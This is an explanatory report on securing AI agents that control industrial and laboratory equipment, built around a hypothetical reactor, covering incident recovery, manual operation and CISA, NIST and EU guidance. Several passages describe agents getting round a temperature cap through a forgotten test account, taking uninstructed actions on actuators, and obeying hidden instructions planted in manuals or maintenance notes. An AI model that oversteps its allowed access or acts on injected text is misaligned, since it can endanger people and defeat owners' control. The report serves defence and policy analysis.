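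The best agent performed nearly as well as an idealised one that could see everything the attacker did. In the simulation, it consistently beat a simple rule that reset a machine when the expected damage passed a threshold. It did somewhat worse on the imitation plant than in the simulation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent had an important advantage because it used a model of how the attacker behaves to update its guesses. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's habits in advance. Le and Stadler also did not test other kinds of attack or other networks.

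The agent's willingness to reboot depends on the costs its designers assigned:

| Event | Cost in the model |
|---|---|
| Resetting one supervisory computer | 2 |
| Resetting one tank's process | 3 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |
| Leaving a tank under the attacker's influence | 10 for every 30-second step |

At a 30% probability of tampering, the expected damage over the next step is 3, the same as the cost of resetting the tank. On these figures, it would be reasonable for an agent to reset tanks at that point, even though it would be wrong seven times out of ten. But if a reboot would ruin a batch that the reactor's owner values at 100, the damage would have to continue for more than ten steps, or five minutes, to justify it, even if the agent were certain of an attack.

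These numbers are model settings, not measured losses. Le and Stadler left out operational safety and assumed that resets take effect immediately. If the reactor's PLC took three minutes to restart and the cooling stopped in the meantime, a reaction adding 1 °C per minute would heat the contents from 78 °C to 81 °C. A mistaken reboot could then cause the accident that the agent was meant to prevent. The team plans to include safety constraints when it tests the method on an industrial testbed.

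Packet counts are a poor way to catch an authorised agent's mistakes, because a message that sets a reactor to 90 °C produces about as much traffic as one that sets it to 60 °C.

Results from ordinary computer networks are encouraging but don't settle whether such agents should be used in a plant. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents defended a virtual office-style network more efficiently than a hand-written policy and came closest to the performance of human operators. For now, a plant could use the probabilities without the automatic resets. Pogorelec suggests a console that displays the probability that an attacker controls each machine and leaves the decision to a person. An owner could still automate actions that are safe even when the alarm is false, such as preventing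 the agent that operates the plant from raising the temperature.

### Restoring programs, settings and notes

Recovery can take much longer than detection. The SANS Institute's 2025 survey found that almost one in five incidents took more than a month to remedy fully. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the longest shutdown in the 2026 survey lasted a year.

Powell and colleagues recommend keeping trusted copies of programs and settings, along with spare hardware. They built a small production line with a conveyor and a robot, and worked through several attacks on it. To recover from an unauthorised command, they reinstall the PLC's programming software, fetch the PLC's program from storage that nobody can overwrite, and load it with a new password. Reinstalling the software matters because a compromised workstation can infect the PLC again, as Stuxnet showed.

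A backup may not work when it is needed. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), Shankar Somasundaram describes plants that had a controller's backup but couldn't confirm that its settings were still correct, because they had lost the engineer who knew the reasons for them. He adds that a backup often behaves unexpectedly if staff have never restored it to a live controller, and that a plant may wait two weeks for the manufacturer's engineer. He runs Asimily, which sells inventories of connected devices, but his advice is easy to test. The reactor's owner could load the backup onto a spare PLC once a year and store the reason for each limit beside the file. The spare could also replace the original if an attack permanently disabled it, as happened in Forescout's experiment.

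When an agent operates the system, recovery also includes restoring the agent's drivers, tool descriptions, gateway limits and saved notes. The notes may still contain the false entry about the thermometer.

Knowing what equipment is connected probably helps organisations recover faster. In a Honeywell Technologies survey of 603 leaders, 42% of organisations with a good equipment inventory recovered from their most serious incident within six hours, compared with 25% of the others. Help Net Security cautions that the second group had only 91 respondents and that well-organised companies may recover faster for other reasons.

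### Checking the vessel before restarting

A restored program may start from assumptions that are no longer true. The reactor's PLC might begin at "add reagent" when the vessel already contains a full dose, or a laboratory's robotic arm might move as if its gripper were empty when it is still holding a plate. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* (2026) observes that an organisation can recover its files and still not know whether to trust its machinery, control logic and displays.

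Before restarting the reactor, a person should therefore check the temperature with a separate thermometer, inspect the level and the vent, and confirm that the stirrer turns. Weighing the reagent bottle would show how much the pump delivered, even if the agent's transcript ends before the confirmation. If the contents have sat for hours at an unknown temperature, it may be safest to dispose of them under a chemist's supervision and start again.

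The laboratory must also decide which results to discard. Suppose staff compare the thermometer with a second one every morning, and the two agree on Tuesday but not on Wednesday. Every run since Tuesday's check is suspect, because nobody knows when the fault began. Checking twice a day would roughly halve the number of runs in doubt.

Suspect samples, especially irreplaceable ones, should go into separate storage until someone has investigated. The data need a label that keeps software from using them. In a self-driving laboratory, false results may already have influenced which experiments were run next, so the planning software should return to its state before the first suspect run. The later measurements may still be accurate, but they may come from experiments that the laboratory would not otherwise have run.

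### Running the process by hand

While computers are out of service, people may have to run the equipment themselves. In the 2026 SANS survey, only 15% of practitioners said they were fully capable of sustaining safe production manually, without central control software, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% did not know.

Security leaders were far more optimistic. All those surveyed expected their plants to keep running if attackers compromised the whole office network, with 62% relying temporarily on manual controls and 38% on isolated industrial systems. The leaders were a smaller sample and answered a different question, so the two sets of answers aren't directly comparable. Help Net Security also reports that only 14% of the leaders said their organisations routinely carried out technical tests. Plant managers and front-line staff, who would have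 to run the controls, were required to take part in 58% of planning exercises, while office security staff were required in 83%.

Practice seems to help organisations recover faster. Among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and fully included industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These recovery times are the organisations' own estimates, not measurements.

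Manual operation also depends on who is available. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create a severe operational risk. The reactor's owner could test whether the night staff can run it manually by disconnecting the agent and the HMI for a whole shift, with only water in the vessel. The staff would have to hold the water at 60 °C using a gauge and the heater's own switch.

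## What governments and industry advise on AI in control systems

Governments also advise owners to keep manual control available as a last resort. CISA and ASD's ACSC say in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* that any process using AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. Nine agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published this voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025.

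### Four principles

The first principle is to understand the risks of AI and to train staff, so that they can question its output and still run the plant without it. The second is to consider whether a process needs AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest looking at established technology first. A PLC already holds the hypothetical reactor at 60 °C, so an agent would have to do something more, such as choosing the next experiment. In the agencies' example, the owner of a generator wants 30 days' warning of a failure and will judge the AI by whether it cuts downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%.

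The second principle also covers suppliers, because some control equipment now comes with AI built in. An owner who doesn't ask about this could acquire an AI system unknowingly when replacing a temperature controller. The agencies want contracts that require the vendor to disclose AI features, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the owner switch it off. They expect devices that can modify control on their own to become more common.

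The third principle concerns governance and testing. Owners should assign responsibilities, then test the AI on dedicated test equipment, move to realistic trials that may include real controllers, and only then try it in production. The fourth covers oversight and failsafes. The agencies recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, and setting thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI.

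They also ask owners to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of real problems. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's commands to the reactor is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous commands but also flags 1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 commands it would raise about 110 alarms, only ten of them real, and staff might soon stop checking them.

### What the agencies advise on agents that issue commands

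The agencies map uses of AI onto the Purdue model and put language models mostly at the business levels. An agent that changes the reactor's set point doesn't fit neatly into this map, because it may run on the business network while acting on a PLC at level 1.

The guidance doesn't prohibit such an agent, but it advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays. Where AI updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention. For example, if two thermometers disagreed, the reactor's agent might need a person's approval to continue.

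The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may not be reliable enough. The guidance doesn't define a safety decision. On the reactor, whether choosing a set point counts as one depends on the other protections. Choosing 65 °C instead of 60 °C affects only the batch if a mechanical cut-out will stop the heater in time, but every set point is a safety decision if nothing else limits the heater. A sensible reading is that a language model may choose settings only where separate equipment would prevent injury even if the model made the worst possible choice.

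The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes readings to the AI through one-way transfers and intermediate storage, and the AI has no lasting connection back into that network. This works for analysis but doesn't specify how the AI should send a set point back. An owner could have the agent leave a single number on a server in the buffer network. A small program beside the PLC would fetch the number every minute, check that it was between 20 °C and 75 °C, and write it to the PLC. No outside computer could then open a connection to the reactor, but a false maintenance note could still lead the agent to leave 75 °C on the server.

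Other gaps in the guidance matter more to a laboratory. The agencies name prompt injection as a risk but don't explain how to stop text in a manual from influencing a command. They don't discuss separate permissions for each tool, protocols such as MCP, scripts that keep running after an agent's session ends, or settings that are dangerous only in combination. Their detailed monitoring example is a maintenance system that can only read data. They acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems.

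The named contributors may partly explain this emphasis. Five of the six (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) sell networking or security products, and only BP mainly runs industrial plants. The list includes no AI developer or instrument maker, though unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also contributed.

### NIST's work on agents

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains that the new term covers the same technologies, so NIST's advice on "SI agents" applies to ordinary AI agents.

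NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* is the project closest to the reactor owner's needs. It will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, the project had produced a concept paper and an annotated outline on predictive AI, but its page listed no public draft for agents.

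The OT overlay adapts the same catalogue, so an owner could eventually apply the agent overlay to the tool server and the OT overlay to the PLC. But the two overlays have different aims. The planned AI overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A request for 90 °C that arrives unaltered from a valid account could satisfy all three and still overheat the reactor.

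NIST has finished one document on agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which it wrote with NSA and CISA and published on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit organisations that deploy them. The advice includes minimal access, a list of permitted network connections, a monitored gateway, and a fast way to stop an agent. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A forgotten test account on the tool server is therefore a likely way for an agent to get around the reactor's 75 °C cap.

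The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. One example it gives is unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a conventional cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information.

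The definition separates events that could do the same damage to the reactor:

| What happens | Would it count as a control incident? |
|---|---|
| The agent is told to stay below 70 °C, finds an unprotected connection and sets 74 °C | Yes, if the action is significant |
| The agent sets 74 °C because of a hidden instruction in a manual | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| The agent mistakes a jammed stirrer for a lost connection and keeps heating within its limits | Probably not, because it broke no rule |

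An owner's response plan should cover all three, since the contents need cooling whatever the cause. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), an executive at a security firm, similarly objects that the practices serve AI laboratories and leave out the identity systems through which deployed agents act. The objection is partly fair, because although the document calls for least privilege and credential management, it gives a company that buys an agent little help in applying them.

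More suitable guidance may follow. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident-response guide and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which could cover the jammed stirrer. Participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft of 9 November, classifies attacks on AI and defences against them. It gives standards writers a shared vocabulary, but an owner can't use it to configure a gateway. NIST also began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and has proposed work on agent identity.

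In January, NIST proposed adding material on AI to its OT guide, by Stouffer and colleagues. It released a public draft of the guide's fourth revision on 21 September and took comments until 30 November. NIST's summary of the changes lists more sectors, cloud connections, asset management, network monitoring and zero trust, but not AI. For now, NIST's work on agents and its work on OT have little in common beyond the control catalogue and general principles such as least privilege.

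NIST is investing $20 million in two research centres, one for AI in manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyber threats, according to SC Media's *What AI forces us to confront in OT and critical infrastructure*.

### Binding rules in the EU

Three EU laws reach some of this equipment, mostly through the companies that sell it:

| Law | When it applies | What it could cover |
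|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | A stirred reactor, robotic arm or liquid handler |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | PLCs, connected instruments and their software |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Originally from August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU moved in 2026 to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | AI used as a safety component in certain infrastructure and products |

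The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design machines so that connecting another device doesn't create a hazard. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create one, and the machine must record interventions in its safety software. Safety components that change their behaviour through machine learning need an independent assessment. Someone who modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer didn't foresee can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a hazard that requires new protective equipment. Connecting an agent to the reactor within its existing limits probably wouldn't transfer those duties, but rebuilding the reactor so that the agent could run it at 95 °C might.

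The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A reactor that a research group built for one project might therefore be exempt, but a commercial liquid handler generally would not be.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of connected products must report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning about it. From December 2027, they must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The reactor's PLC may last 15 years, so it could still run without security updates after its support ends. The Act doesn't cover a tool server that a laboratory writes only for its own use, because the server is never placed on the market.

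The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, counts a component as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The cut-out matters here too, because an agent whose worst command can only spoil a batch has a weaker link to safety than one whose mistake could burst the vessel. A safety component is high-risk only in the settings that the Act lists, such as water and electricity supply or certain products that need independent assessment. The EU has also moved to regulate AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so some self-driving laboratories fall outside it altogether.

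### Medicines and regulated laboratories

The rules are stricter if the reactor makes a medicine. US regulations on electronic records require time-stamped audit trails, checks that only authorised people can perform an operation and, where appropriate, checks that steps happen in the permitted order. Each electronic signature must belong to one person, so an agent could propose a reactor temperature of 65 °C but couldn't sign the batch record. US manufacturing rules also let only authorised personnel change master production records and require a written justification for any departure from a procedure.

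In the EU, Annex 11 of the guide to good manufacturing practice requires manufacturers to control changes to computerised systems. This could be hard with an online AI model, because its supplier may update it after the manufacturer has validated the process. In July 2025 the European Commission consulted on a new Annex 22 about AI. The consultation text limited critical uses to models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input, and it stated that language models should not be used for them. That would keep a language model from choosing the reactor's temperature during commercial production. A heating program that an agent had written and people had validated would be easier to justify, because the model would not take part in the run.

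Laboratories that test the safety of medicines and chemicals for regulators follow rules called good laboratory practice. The US version gives one study director overall responsibility and, where data collection is automated, requires the laboratory to identify the person responsible for entering data. An AI agent can't fill either role. Most academic research falls outside these rules, so a university group could let an agent change a protocol on its own, which a regulated laboratory could not allow.

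### Whether zones and conduits are enough

Some practitioners think existing standards already keep most of the risk contained. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant following ISA/IEC 62443 should have "little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that a conduit allows only the communication the owner has explicitly permitted. If the reactor's new controller contains an AI model that tries to contact its maker's cloud service, the firewall will block the connection.

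Food Engineering cites an IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of those organisations, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. The breaches were of business systems, but they suggest that familiar security measures, properly applied, would prevent many problems.

Restricting traffic through the conduit works less well for an agent that the owner has authorised to change the set point, because the conduit has to carry the agent's commands, good or bad. AI inside the zone can also make a bad decision without contacting anything outside it. Reynolds was discussing embedded AI and its connections, so his reassurance does not cover every agent.

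ISA/IEC 62443 contains more than zones and conduits. It also requires a control system to validate the content, as well as the form, of inputs that affect the process. An engineer could meet this requirement with a 75 °C cap in the PLC, but the standard doesn't supply the number or identify which combinations of settings are dangerous. Plants must work these out themselves, and they seem to have done little of this for AI. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a survey sponsored by security vendors, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation.

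### The coalition's case for stronger policy

Others think official advice should require more. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, argues that keeping essential services running should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic cybersecurity, the use of AI for defence, and resilience during disruption. The coalition wants stronger requirements for secure product design, protection for equipment that owners can't patch, and more money for operators with few resources.

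In October the coalition had also called for a binding CISA directive on control equipment in federal agencies. The coalition cited recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). Many of the affected devices were exposed to the internet, had default passwords or none, or shared a network with other systems. The directive could cover federal laboratories, which are among the more than 8,000 buildings that civilian agencies own or lease. It wouldn't apply directly to a reactor at a university or private company.

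The coalition's members stand to gain from these proposals, since requirements and funding for better OT security would probably increase demand for their products. In a letter to NIST, OT Cyber Coalition (2022) described itself as a group of leading cybersecurity vendors and named Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable as its founders. ABI Research reported that a lobbying firm would represent it in Washington. Nozomi also contributed to the agencies' 2025 guidance and sponsored the survey on AI decisions, so these sources are less independent of one another than they appear. These commercial interests and shared sources don't make the advice wrong.

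Lee (2026), who runs the monitoring company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industry is adopting AI faster than it is monitoring its control networks.

John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, objects to the coalition's report for a different reason. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), he calls the recommendations great advice that organisations needed 15 or 20 years ago. He says many old systems can't easily be replaced, and isolating some of them would cause serious operational problems. Stricter rules might therefore do more to increase paperwork and exemptions than to make equipment safer.

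Both sides are partly right about the reactor. A rule against default passwords would remove an easy way for attackers to get in, but it can't add authentication to an old PLC that doesn't support it. Replacing the PLC might mean revalidating the whole process, whereas the owner could fit a mechanical cut-out to the heater between batches. A plant that runs continuously might have to wait months to do even that. Strand's objection is therefore a good reason to let owners meet a requirement in more than one way, but a weaker reason to have no requirement.

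The coalition's report is also mainly about attackers who use AI and defenders who could use it. Better passwords and monitoring would make it harder for an intruder to reach the reactor, but would do little about an authorised agent that misreads a manual.

### What read-only access gives up

The most cautious reading of the official advice is that agents may see data but never send commands. The objection that this removes much of what laboratories and manufacturers want from agents is stronger when equipment needs frequent decisions. If a reactor's set point changes twice a day, an operator can enter the agent's recommendations in a couple of minutes. But Claude ran 363 laser experiments unattended at QuEra. Entering the settings by hand, at one minute per experiment, would have taken about six hours, and someone would have had to stay all night.

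In the SANS survey reported by Help Net Security, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends limiting the value of any set point from an AI system and how fast it can change, much as control systems do with set points from operators. He also recommends flagging unusual values and having a person approve any change related to safety, such as a new alarm limit.

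These checks fit the agencies' guidance better than a blanket ban on write access. They would let the agent choose temperatures within a tested range while preventing it from changing alarms and control programs. The owner could first give the agent read-only access for a month and compare its recommendations with what the operators did. If the operators rejected three of 60 recommendations, their reasons would help the owner decide which settings, if any, the agent should control.
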